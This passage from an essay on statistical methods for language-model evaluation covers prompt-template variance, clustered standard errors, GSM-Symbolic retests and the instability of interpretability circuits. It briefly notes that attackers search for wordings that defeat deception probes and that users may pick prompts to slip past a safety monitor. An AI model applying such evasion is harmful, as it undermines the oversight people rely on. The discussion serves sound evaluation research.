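The most direct demonstration of the fallacy in a language model comes from Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*. They gave GPT-4 simple tasks with one correct answer. In the counting task, a program generated a list from two words, such as "mango" and "peach", and GPT-4 had to say how often the first word appeared. The researchers then made changes that would hardly matter to a person:

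- The wording: the question came either before the list ("How many times does 'mango' appear in this list") or after it.
- The words: "airedale" and "aspidistra" replaced "mango" and "peach".
- The composition: each entry had a 70% chance of being "mango" instead of 50%.

They tested each condition at five list lengths with 500 newly generated lists per cell, which makes 10,000 queries for this task and about 37,000 in the whole study. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

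| List length | Baseline | Question after the list | Other words | 70/30 composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 96.6 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| 15 | 61.2 | 88.6 | 53.6 | 31.8 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 76.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 43.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 7.6 | 17.6 |

With 500 lists, the usual 95% margin of error for the baseline at length 20 is about 4.4 percentage points. Moving the question raised accuracy by 28 points, and changing the words lowered it by almost 19. Every difference from the baseline in the table was statistically significant except the effect of changing the words at length 10.

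The same change could help in one case and hurt in another, so no constant correction would work. The 70/30 composition made short lists harder and long lists easier. In other tasks, attaching a person's name to each number raised GPT-4's accuracy at finding the median of 11 numbers from 68% to 90%, but lowered its accuracy at sorting them from 95% to 52%. Accuracy at multiplying a two-digit number and a four-digit number was 80% in one order and 69% in the other.

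The 4.4-point margin is correct for a claim restricted to this wording and these two words, with any list. It is far too small for a claim about whether GPT-4 can count. Ball and colleagues concluded that results varied too much between phrasings for a yes-or-no answer to that question.

Ball and colleagues concluded that trivial changes can matter a great deal. This is an existence claim, so two wordings were enough to establish it. Measuring how much a typical rewording matters would take more wordings, which they suggested generating automatically. They also took only one output per list, with the temperature above zero, so their design can't separate differences between lists from randomness in the outputs. The accuracy figures are out of date, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and later models are much stronger.

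### Where prompts come from

Researchers usually write their prompts instead of sampling them, so the error bar is again only a minimum. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* notes that psychologists have to select from a larger pool of items partly because participants get frustrated and drop out. Researchers who study models don't have this problem, so they can define a procedure that produces prompts, such as picking sentences about giving from a large collection of text, and test a random sample of its output. The claim then covers a definite population, although someone still has to argue that the procedure is a good one.

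Messing adds that different wordings count as a sample from one population only if they all measure the same thing, so the task, content, answer format and scoring must stay the same. A prompt that changes the task belongs to another population, even if it looks similar.

More prompts from a narrow procedure can't show how broad a claim should be. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that emeralds are green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Similarly, the 100,000 IOI sentences fit both the claim that GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects with 26 heads and the claim that it uses those heads only for short passages about two named people. Another 100,000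 sentences from the same templates would also fit both. To choose between the claims, a researcher needs prompts for which they predict different results, such as a sentence with three people or one that uses job titles instead of names.

Some populations are small enough to test completely. The 90 two-digit numbers give 8,100 ordered sums, and a researcher can run them all in one template. Ball and colleagues' lists of length 10 had only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions. Once a researcher has tested every member, the choice of fillers adds no uncertainty to a claim about that population. Treating the fillers as random would then make the error bar too wide, as NIST points out for benchmark accuracy. But the template is still a choice, so running all 8,100 sums in the form "34 + 57 =" doesn't show what the model does with "34 plus 57 equals", or with the same sum inside a word problem.

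The right population of prompts also depends on what the result is for. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out that averaging over a benchmark gives every prompt the same weight, which makes sense only if the prompts represent the intended use. To test how much the weights matter, they drew 100,000 random sets of them for each of four benchmarks. On three benchmarks, a model's accuracy could shift by up to 10%. On one of those three, a test of logical inference, the top two models changed places in about half of the weightings. On the fourth, a test of news summaries, scores moved by at most 3% and the ranking almost never changed. Random weights don't correspond to any real use, so these figures show how easily a ranking can change, but not how wrong it is for a given user.

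Faithfulness scores also depend on how prompt types are weighted. The IOI circuit scores higher on sentences that name the giver first, so its average depends on the proportion of such sentences in the dataset. A random-effects analysis can put an error bar on the average for the mixture the researcher chose, but it can't determine which mixture is right.

### The worst prompt

Safety often depends on the worst prompt rather than the average one. An attacker will look for wording that defeats a deception probe, so good average performance on typical prompts offers little protection. Even without an attacker, averages can hide the cases that matter. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, 94% of responses counted as safe, and the AI judges disagreed mostly about the remaining borderline cases.

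The objection is right about averages, and a random-effects model does not solve the problem by itself. Such a model usually assumes that prompt effects follow a bell curve around the mean, and a few hundred ordinary prompts provide very little evidence about whether the extreme tail follows that shape. Finding the worst prompt requires a deliberate search. A successful search proves that the safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful one proves much less, since a better search might have succeeded.

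Random prompts can be used to estimate how often a safety failure occurs when nobody is trying to cause it. If a monitor misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, a service that receives a million of them will let through about 1,000. Saying that the miss rate is low is the same as making the near-universal claim that the monitor catches almost every dangerous request. A random sample can put an upper bound on that rate, but the bound applies only to prompts from the sampled population, so it stops being valid once users start choosing prompts to get past the monitor.

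### Other models

A circuit found on every new prompt in GPT-2 small may still be absent from other models, so whether to treat models as random is a separate decision from whether to treat prompts as random. A sample of models is needed if the claim is about how language models identify indirect objects, rather than only how GPT-2 small does.

Generalizing across models raises a difficulty that prompts don't, because it is unclear what would count as the same circuit. Head 3 in a layer of one model has no special relation to head 3 in the same layer of another, since the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models could correspond:

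- Functional: they do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they lie at a similar depth in the network.
- Relational: they connect to other components in a similar way.
- Configurational: they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

Trott considers only the functional correspondence strictly necessary, but each of the other correspondences makes it more plausible that the mechanisms are the same.

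Trott studied when and where heads that attend to the preceding token form in Pythia, a family of open models. The study covered four model sizes, with nine versions of each trained from different random starting weights. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all of them, after about 1,000 training steps, and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variance in how their attention developed. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. Their position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. So a claim about when these heads appear generalizes across this family better than a claim about where they are. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and did not test whether they do the same job. All the models also came from one family trained on the same data, so the result is weak evidence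 about other families.

Evidence about how prompts affect one model doesn't automatically apply to another either. In the plastic-bottle experiment, 12% of the variance in originality came from particular combinations of model and prompt. xAI's Grok 4.1 ranked first of the 12 models when the prompt called it the most creative person on the planet, but as low as eleventh with other prompts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with all ten prompts.

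## Prompt variation in the standard error

The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of prompts. It counts 100 fillings of one template as 100 separate pieces of evidence, so it is too small whenever fillings of the same template tend to give similar results.

### Variance from templates, items and outputs

Take an experiment with *T* templates, *m* items from each template and *r* outputs for each item. Every score is a sum of four parts:

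$$y_{tik} = \mu + a_t + b_{ti} + e_{tik}$$

Here μ is the average over the whole prompt population, which is what the researcher wants to know. The term *a* is how much a template differs from that average, *b* is how much an item differs from its template's average, and *e* is the random variation in a single output. Their variances are called the variance components.

The mean of all the scores is μ plus the average of *T* template differences, *Tm* item differences and *Tmr* output differences. An average of *n* independent values has 1/*n* of the variance of a single value, and the variances of independent parts add up. So

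$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{Tm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{output}}}{Tmr}$$

and the standard error is the square root of this. Extra fillings (a larger *m*) do nothing to the template term, and extra outputs (a larger *r*) shrink only the output term.

Patching experiments measure logits, so the variance between outputs to the same prompt is practically zero. For generated text, it can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a test with right-or-wrong scoring and independent questions, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance between outputs to the same question averages 1/6. Asking every question twice cuts the variance of the mean score by a third, asking six times cuts it by five ninths,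 and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds.

If the answer is a single token, the researcher can remove the output term by scoring each question with the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove it. At temperature zero, the model always gets a true-or-false question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it used to be right 40% of the time. If the questions' probabilities of a right answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

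The formula also assumes that items from different templates are unrelated, which is often untrue. The IOI sentences draw on the same 100 names in all 15 templates, so names and templates are crossed. If the result depends on the name, the variance needs another term, roughly the variance between names divided by the number of names. In Ball and colleagues' baseline counting task, all the lists used "mango" and "peach", so the equivalent term would be divided by one. *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), describes a calculation for crossed data called two-way clustering. It adds the variances found by grouping the data each way, then subtracts the part counted twice.

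### Intraclass correlation and design effect

With one output per item, the intraclass correlation is the template variance as a share of the total:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{template}} + \sigma^2_{\text{item}}}$$

It is 0 if the template makes no difference, and 1 if all fillings of a template give the same result. Any output variance counts as part of the item variance here. Putting ρ into the variance formula gives

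$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}{Tm} \times \left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

The fraction is the variance for *Tm* independent prompts, and the bracket is the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. This number can't exceed *T*/ρ, however many fillings a researcher adds.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher patches one attention head on 10 templates with 100 prompts each and finds an average effect of 0.15. The standard deviation is 0.10 between templates and 0.20 between prompts from the same template.

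| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.10² + 0.20² | 0.05 |
| Naive standard error | √(0.05/1,000) | 0.007 |
| Correct standard error | √(0.10²/10 + 0.20²/1,000) | 0.032 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.01/0.05 | 0.20 |
| Design effect | 1 + 99 × 0.20 | 20.8 |
| Equivalent independent prompts | 1,000/20.8 | 48 |

The naive standard error is too small by a factor of 4.6. Templates account for only a fifth of the variance in single scores but 96% of the variance in the mean, because averaging over 1,000 items removes nearly all the item variation. Using ten times as many fillings would lower the standard error only from 0.0322 to 0.0317.

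A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. With ten templates the multiplier should be 2.26, from the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, because ten templates give only a rough estimate of the spread between templates. The interval for the average effect is then 0.08 to 0.22, compared with a naive interval of 0.136 to 0.164.

### The effect in a new template

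A confidence interval describes the average over templates. Someone who wants to use the result on a new template needs a prediction interval, which also includes the new template's own difference from the average:

$$0.15 \pm 2.26 \times \sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.032^2}$$

The prediction interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.39. More templates would shrink the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval could never become much narrower than −0.05 to 0.35, because templates really differ.

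The four kinds of claim distinguished earlier fare differently:

| Claim | Evidence | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the head affects some of these prompts | The measured effects, against a control | Yes, if the control shows less |
| Restricted: the head has an average effect near 0.15 in these ten templates | 0.138 to 0.162 (templates fixed) | Yes |
| Average: the head has a positive average effect across templates of this kind | 0.08 to 0.22 | Yes, but an average effect above 0.10 is not established |
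| Near-universal: the head has a positive effect in almost any such template | −0.09 to 0.39 | No |

If the two standard deviations were exactly right and the differences were normally distributed, the head would have a negative average effect in about 7% of templates and a negative effect on about 25% of individual prompts. Readers could not learn this from a paper that reported only an effect of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.007.

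### Measured correlations

The correction ranges from slight to very large in published evaluations. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM presents each maths problem in ten languages.

| Test | Naive standard error | Standard error allowing for groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
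| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

The MGSM ratio implies a design effect of about 3.5 and therefore an intraclass correlation of about 0.28.

Templates can produce much higher correlations. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) estimated an intraclass correlation of 0.74 for a small maths model's accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, including two harder sets of variants. If the model could solve one problem from a template, it could usually solve the others. Qiu then drew many samples of 100 problems, always with the same mix of difficulty levels. The standard deviation of the average score across samples was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates.

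The design effect for ten variants per template is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so the standard deviation should have grown by a factor of 2.8. It grew by a factor of 3.5 instead, because samples of 100 templates from the 250 available overlapped heavily and varied less than samples from an unlimited supply would. Survey statisticians handle this with a finite-population correction, which multiplies the template term by the share of templates left out of the sample. With this correction, Qiu predicted a factor of 3.49, close to the measured 3.52.

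The correction applies to a claim about the 250 GSM-Symbolic templates, but not to one about all the maths problems that someone could turn into templates.

The intraclass correlation varies too much with the dataset, the AI system and the scoring rule for one study's value to be reused in others. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a median correlation of only 0.034 between tasks from the same project, and the correlation varied about tenfold across the AI systems tested. Even on the same GSM-Symbolic problems, the estimate fell from 0.74 to 0.28 when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. A researcher who studies patching effects therefore has to estimate the correlation from patching data.

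Even a low correlation can be a problem, because the design effect also grows with the number of fillings. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the errors can be large in big groups even if the correlation within them is very small. If the intraclass correlation for the IOI sentences were just 0.01, the 100,000 sentences from 15 templates would be equivalent to fewer than 1,500 independent ones, and at 0.20 they would be equivalent to 75.

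Differences between groups don't always add uncertainty, though. Qiu divided another maths test, MATH-500, into 35 groups by subject and difficulty, and found a correlation of 0.40 within groups. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of groups changed from sample to sample, but 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix. In the IOI task, the order of the two names also affects faithfulness systematically. A researcher who always uses equal numbers of prompts in each order can leave that difference out of the error bar if the claim is about an even mixture.

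### Clustered standard errors

In a real study the researcher has only the scores and has to estimate the variance from them. The most common method in economics, and the one that Miller recommends for evaluations, is the clustered standard error:

$$SE^2_{\text{clustered}} = SE^2_{\text{naive}} + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}(s_{ic} - \bar{s})(s_{jc} - \bar{s})$$

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *c* is a cluster, such as a template, and *i* and *j* are two different prompts in that cluster. If both prompts score above the overall mean, or both below, the product of their deviations from it is positive and increases the standard error. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays close to its naive value.

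When all templates have the same number of items, a simpler method gives almost the same answer. The researcher averages the scores within each template, treats the *T* averages as the data, and divides their standard deviation by √*T*. This is the by-item test, F2, with templates in place of words. In the patching example, the ten averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.102, and dividing by √10 gives 0.032 again.

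To claim that one attention head matters more than another, the researcher should subtract one head's effect from the other's on each prompt before clustering. Suppose both heads have the variances in the example and their effects have a correlation of 0.5 at both levels. The standard error of the difference is then 0.032, compared with 0.046 if the researcher ignores the pairing.

Clustered standard errors need no assumption about how scores within a template are related, but they need many templates. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that the usual theory assumes the number of clusters grows without limit. With few clusters, or with a few that are much larger than the rest, tests can produce far too many false positives. They suggest two safeguards. The jackknife recalculates the result with each cluster left out in turn and uses the spread of the results to estimate the standard error.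 The wild cluster bootstrap randomly flips the signs of whole clusters' deviations to create artificial datasets with no effect, then counts how often these give a result as extreme as the real one. With five templates there are only 32 patterns of signs, so the bootstrap can't give a precise p-value.

### Resampling whole templates

Another method is the bootstrap. The researcher draws *T* templates at random from those tested, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. All of a template's items are included each time it is drawn. The researcher recalculates the result, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The bootstrap works for statistics that have no simple formula for the standard error, such as the ratio that defines faithfulness. Resampling single prompts rather than templates would reproduce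 the naive standard error.

Qiu checked how often such intervals contained the true score on GSM-Symbolic, again with 100 problems per sample. A correct 95% interval should contain the true score 95% of the time.

| Sample | Ordinary interval | Resampling templates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 69% | 93% |
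| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about equally wide in all four designs, while the real uncertainty more than tripled. Resampling templates corrected most of this error but still understated the uncertainty with ten templates. On SWE-bench, intervals from resampling whole projects covered the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because a sample from one project contains no information about how much projects differ.

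Qiu addressed this by estimating the intraclass correlation from separate questions, then widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% in the GSM-Symbolic designs with repeated templates. But when the measure was success within 16 attempts, coverage with ten templates was only 76%. The method also requires earlier results for the same measure and a similar model, which a researcher studying a newly found circuit won't usually have.

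### Mixed logistic models

Many scores are yes or no, such as whether the model gave the right answer. A mixed logistic model, the version of the mixed-effects model for such data, predicts the log-odds of success:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + u_t + \beta_1 x$$

where *p* is the probability of a right answer, *u* is the random intercept for template *t*, and *x* is 0 or 1 for the two conditions being compared. Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of success change from one condition to the other.

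The same odds ratio corresponds to different changes in accuracy for easy and hard prompts. An odds ratio of 0.23 lowers a 50% chance of success to 19%, but a 95% chance only to 81%. To state the average change in accuracy, researchers therefore have to convert the result back into percentages.

These models can separate several influences at once, but they depend on more assumptions than clustered errors do. They assume that template effects are normally distributed on the log-odds scale, and the formula has to include a random slope if the difference between conditions varies across templates. The fit can also fail to converge. A template that the language model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds almost no information about the difference between conditions.

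Mixed models still need many groups. In *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025) recommend linear mixed models for small studies and demonstrate one on 36 scores from six language models built on three architectures. They point out that six separate t-tests would have had a 27% chance of at least one false positive. Their single analysis avoids that problem, but three architectures provide very little information about how much architectures vary in general.

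### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian hierarchical model has the same layers of templates, items and outputs. The researcher also supplies a prior range of plausible values for the average effect and for each variance component, and the data narrow each range. The fitted model gives a range for every quantity, including the spread between templates, so the error bar includes the uncertainty about that spread.

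The model also adjusts each template's estimate according to how many prompts the template has. In the patching example, a template with an average effect of 0.35 over four prompts would get an estimate of 0.25, halfway to the overall mean, because four prompts can easily give a high average by chance. With 100 prompts, the estimate would be 0.34.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes such models for AI evaluations, which often have nested structures and are expensive to run on the most advanced systems. The UK AI Security Institute's accompanying software, also called *HiBayES*, works on logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation program.

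*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) makes the strongest case for the Bayesian approach when data are scarce. Ordinary and clustered standard errors usually rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true accuracy were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, gives a range of 84% to 100%.

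Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, ordinary 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. When the questions came in groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave correct coverage, while ordinary standard errors, clustered standard errors and the bootstrap did not.

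That comparison favours the Bayesian model, because the simulated data came from the same distributions that the model used as its prior. In simulations of other settings, where the data came from distributions that differed from the prior, the model generally still did no worse than the CLT methods. A researcher with real data doesn't know the right prior, and with few templates the prior matters a lot.

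### Too few templates

Bowyer and colleagues advise against CLT methods below a few hundred data points. In a templated dataset, the relevant count is often closer to the number of templates than to the number of prompts, so the IOI dataset, with 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, can still be a small sample. *evalstats*, a statistics package described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), does not report statistics for fewer than 15 data points, a minimum the IOI templates would just meet.

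A handful of templates gives a very poor estimate of the spread between templates. If ten templates have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 0.07 to 0.18. With three templates and the same standard deviation, it runs from 0.05 to 0.63. The multiplier for the confidence interval of the mean therefore rises from 2.26 with ten templates to 4.30 with three and 12.7 with two. An analysis can avoid this problem only by using outside information, such as a prior or an earlier study.

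Reporting the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation at least lets readers judge the problem. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to report both, and to use bias-corrected methods or sensitivity checks when clusters are few. The calculations are routine. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, implements clustered standard errors and paired comparisons for standard evaluation results, and its documentation describes all of its methods as decades old.

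### GSM-Symbolic retested

The GSM-Symbolic retest combined two of these methods. For each of the 20 models, Długosz and colleagues fitted a mixed logistic model with a random intercept for each template and one fixed effect for whether a question was an original or a variant. They then resampled whole templates 2,000 times, refitted the model each time, and calculated the interval and p-value from the spread of the results.

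The templates differed greatly in difficulty, so treating the 5,000 variants as independent would have been a serious error. The variance of the random intercepts ranged from 5 to 17 on the log-odds scale, corresponding to intraclass correlations of roughly 0.60 to 0.84. Qiu's estimate of 0.74 is similar, although it is for a different model and on the accuracy scale.

Six of the 20 results, including three of the eight significant drops, illustrate the range:

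| Model | Originals correct | Variants correct | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.39) | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.11 to 0.79) | 0.013 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 (0.19 to 0.96) | 0.042 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% | 69.9% | 0.48 (0.21 to 1.07) | 0.078 |
| gemma-2-27b-it | 90% | 87.6% | 0.58 (0.14 to 1.81) | 0.38 |
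| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 33% | 35.5% | 1.25 (0.64 to 2.43) | 0.51 |

Mathstral and Llama-3-8B-Instruct have almost the same estimated drop, but only Mathstral's is among the eight significant ones. Across all 20 models, every significant drop was at least 6.9 percentage points and every non-significant one was at most 7.1. So the significance test mostly separated drops above about seven points from smaller ones, and it would usually have missed a real drop of three or four points. The interval for gemma-2-27b-it includes both a fall in the odds of a right answer to a seventh of their original level and a rise of 80%. A non-significant result this imprecise is not evidence that the model performs equally well on the variants.

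The low precision comes mainly from the original problems. Each problem has 50 variants but only one original, so the accuracy on originals depends on just 100 questions, and adding more variants would hardly improve the precision.

### Larger numbers in the variants

The variants contain larger numbers, although GSM-Symbolic states that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found that the distributions differ by 12 percentage points at their widest gap. This matters because language models make more arithmetic errors with longer numbers, which is a different problem from being unable to reason.

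To separate the two, they scored every question by the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its numbers and added this score to the regression as a second fixed effect. Four of the eight models lost significance, but this is weaker evidence that larger numbers explain the drop than it looks, because the estimate barely moved for some of the four. The odds ratio for gemma-2b went from 0.42 to 0.49, while its p-value went from 0.03 to 0.08. The odds ratio for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct changed more, from 0.33 to 0.59. Larger numbers probably explain about half of that model's drop and much less of gemma-2b's.

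Długosz and colleagues also retested the eight models with four other prompt formats. Two reworded the worked examples that precede each question, and two asked for a short Python program instead of a written solution. For five models, the drop was not significant in any of the four formats. phi-2 still did significantly worse on the variants in both written formats, by 8 and 17 points, but not when Python did the arithmetic, which is consistent with a weakness in arithmetic.

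Because these eight models were selected for their large drops, some of the drops would probably have shrunk on any retest. The results also show that the prompt format matters, but the main analysis used only one format. Its error bars account for the choice of maths problems but treat the format as fixed, so the count of eight models applies only to that format.

### The missing random slope

The formula has a random intercept for each template but no random slope, an omission that Barr and colleagues warned about in 2013. The drop probably varies between problems, since a model may have memorised some of the original problems and not others.

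Resampling whole templates largely makes up for the omission. If the drop is large for some problems and absent for others, the estimate varies with the problems each resample includes, and the interval widens. Długosz and colleagues found that the single fit and the resampling differed on significance in 14 of 132 tests across all prompt formats. In 11 of the 14, only the single fit gave a significant result, as expected if its standard errors were too small, although five of those fits had also failed to converge properly.

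Adding a random slope to the formula would not have been a practical alternative, because with only one original per problem, it is hard to tell a problem whose variants are really harder from one whose original the model happened to get right. Estimating the slopes would take several originals per template, which could be made, for example, by rewording the existing one without changing its numbers.

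Resampling can't correct problems with the estimate itself. A problem that a model always gets right or always gets wrong contributes almost nothing to the odds ratio, and for gemma-2-27b-it this was true of 56 of the 100 problems. The program also failed to converge in some resamples, which the researchers discarded, including about 40% of those for gemma-2-2b.

### Twenty models and one set of problems

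Twenty tests at the 5% level would produce one false positive on average if no model had changed. After a correction that limits the chance of any false positive among the 20, only phi-2's drop remains significant. But 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. If the models were independent and their scores were equally likely to rise or fall, such a lopsided result would occur about four times in 100,000.

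The models' results are not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those originals happen to be easier than typical fillings of their templates, perhaps because they contain smaller numbers, every model will tend to do worse on the variants. Counting each model as separate evidence would repeat the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A single analysis of all 20 models, with templates and models as crossed random effects, could estimate the average drop properly, but Długosz and colleagues analysed each model separately.

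They also reran the models instead of reanalysing the original scores, and some accuracies differed from the published ones by more than 20 points. They suspect that the model files had changed since the first study, or that small details of formatting differed. All 20 models in the retest are open and have 2 to 27 billion parameters. The retest left out the four OpenAI models in the original study and all models released since, so its results provide little evidence about whether current models would do worse on the variants.

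## Why circuits change when prompts are resampled

A circuit is a set of edges, each either included or excluded, so unlike an average score it has no standard error. Resampling the prompts can leave the circuit unchanged or replace half of its edges, even if the measurements behind it barely change. Méloux and colleagues, who treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, therefore distinguish the edge scores from the rule that uses them to select the circuit.

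### Edge scores and the cutoff

The exact score of an edge *e* on a prompt *x* is the change in the model's performance when the experimenter corrupts that edge alone:

$$s_e(x) = m(N, x) - m(N_{-e}, x)$$

As in the definition of faithfulness, *m* is a performance measure and *N* is the full network. *N*₋ₑ is the same network with edge *e* corrupted. The score *s*ₑ(*x*) varies across prompts, so it is a random variable when the prompt is drawn at random. The target is its mean over the prompt population, θₑ = E[*s*ₑ(*x*)]. The average over the tested prompts estimates θₑ with the usual standard error.

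To select a circuit, Méloux and colleagues start with the 30 edges that have the largest absolute scores. They raise that number, up to 2,000, until the selected edges connect the model's input to its output. They remove dead-end edges, so the final circuit can have far fewer than 30 edges.

A made-up case shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a simpler rule keeps the five highest-scoring edges, and a researcher applies it to two datasets of 100 prompts each:

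| Edge | True mean score | Average in dataset 1 | Average in dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| F | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| G | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

No average differs by more than 0.03 between the datasets. But dataset 1 gives the circuit A, B, C, D, E, and dataset 2 gives A, B, C, F, G. Their Jaccard index, the usual measure of overlap, is the number of edges they share divided by the number found in either, which is 3/7, or 0.43. The true scores of the two circuits add up to 2.71 and 2.67, so if the effects of edges add, the circuits perform almost equally well.

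Ranking D and E correctly takes many prompts. If each edge's score has a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts, about half its mean, and the two scores vary independently, the gap of 0.01 reaches two standard errors only at about 1,800 prompts. With a standard deviation of 0.45, it takes about 16,000. Requiring a connected path can make the circuit vary even more between samples, because if E receives its input only through D, E drops out of the circuit whenever D does.

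### Exact and approximate scores

Exact scores require a separate patched run for every edge on every prompt. GPT-2 small has roughly 30,000 edges, so 1,000 prompts would take about 30 million runs. Most researchers instead use edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores all the edges on a prompt with two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which performance changes with that activation. A refinement, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over a series of steps between the corrupted and the clean input.

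Méloux and colleagues compared exact and approximate edge scores on IOI and Greater-Than, only in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean for exact scores, and often larger than the mean for the fast approximations. If scores follow a bell curve, an edge has the opposite of its average effect on about 2% of prompts when the standard deviation is half the mean, and on about 16% when the two are equal.

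The model uses its edges to different degrees on different prompts, but much of the variation in a typical circuit study comes from the shortcut used to measure edge use. It is unknown whether variation in the Llama models splits between these two sources in the same way.

### One hundred bootstrap datasets

The main experiment covered GPT-2 small and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in which the model must continue a phrase such as "The workers" with the correct verb form. Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits on 100 bootstrap samples of the original prompts, and also on newly generated datasets and paraphrases of the original prompts.

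The mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.561 for bootstrap datasets, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.790 means they share about 88%.

The averages hide large differences. The table also gives the circuit error, which is how often the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's:

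| Task | Model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI | Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
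| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement | Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small on agreement is not very informative, because that circuit has only one edge. The Llama circuits for agreement are fairly stable, but their predictions differ from the full model's on about three prompts in four, so a method can return nearly the same circuit every time even when that circuit matches the model poorly.

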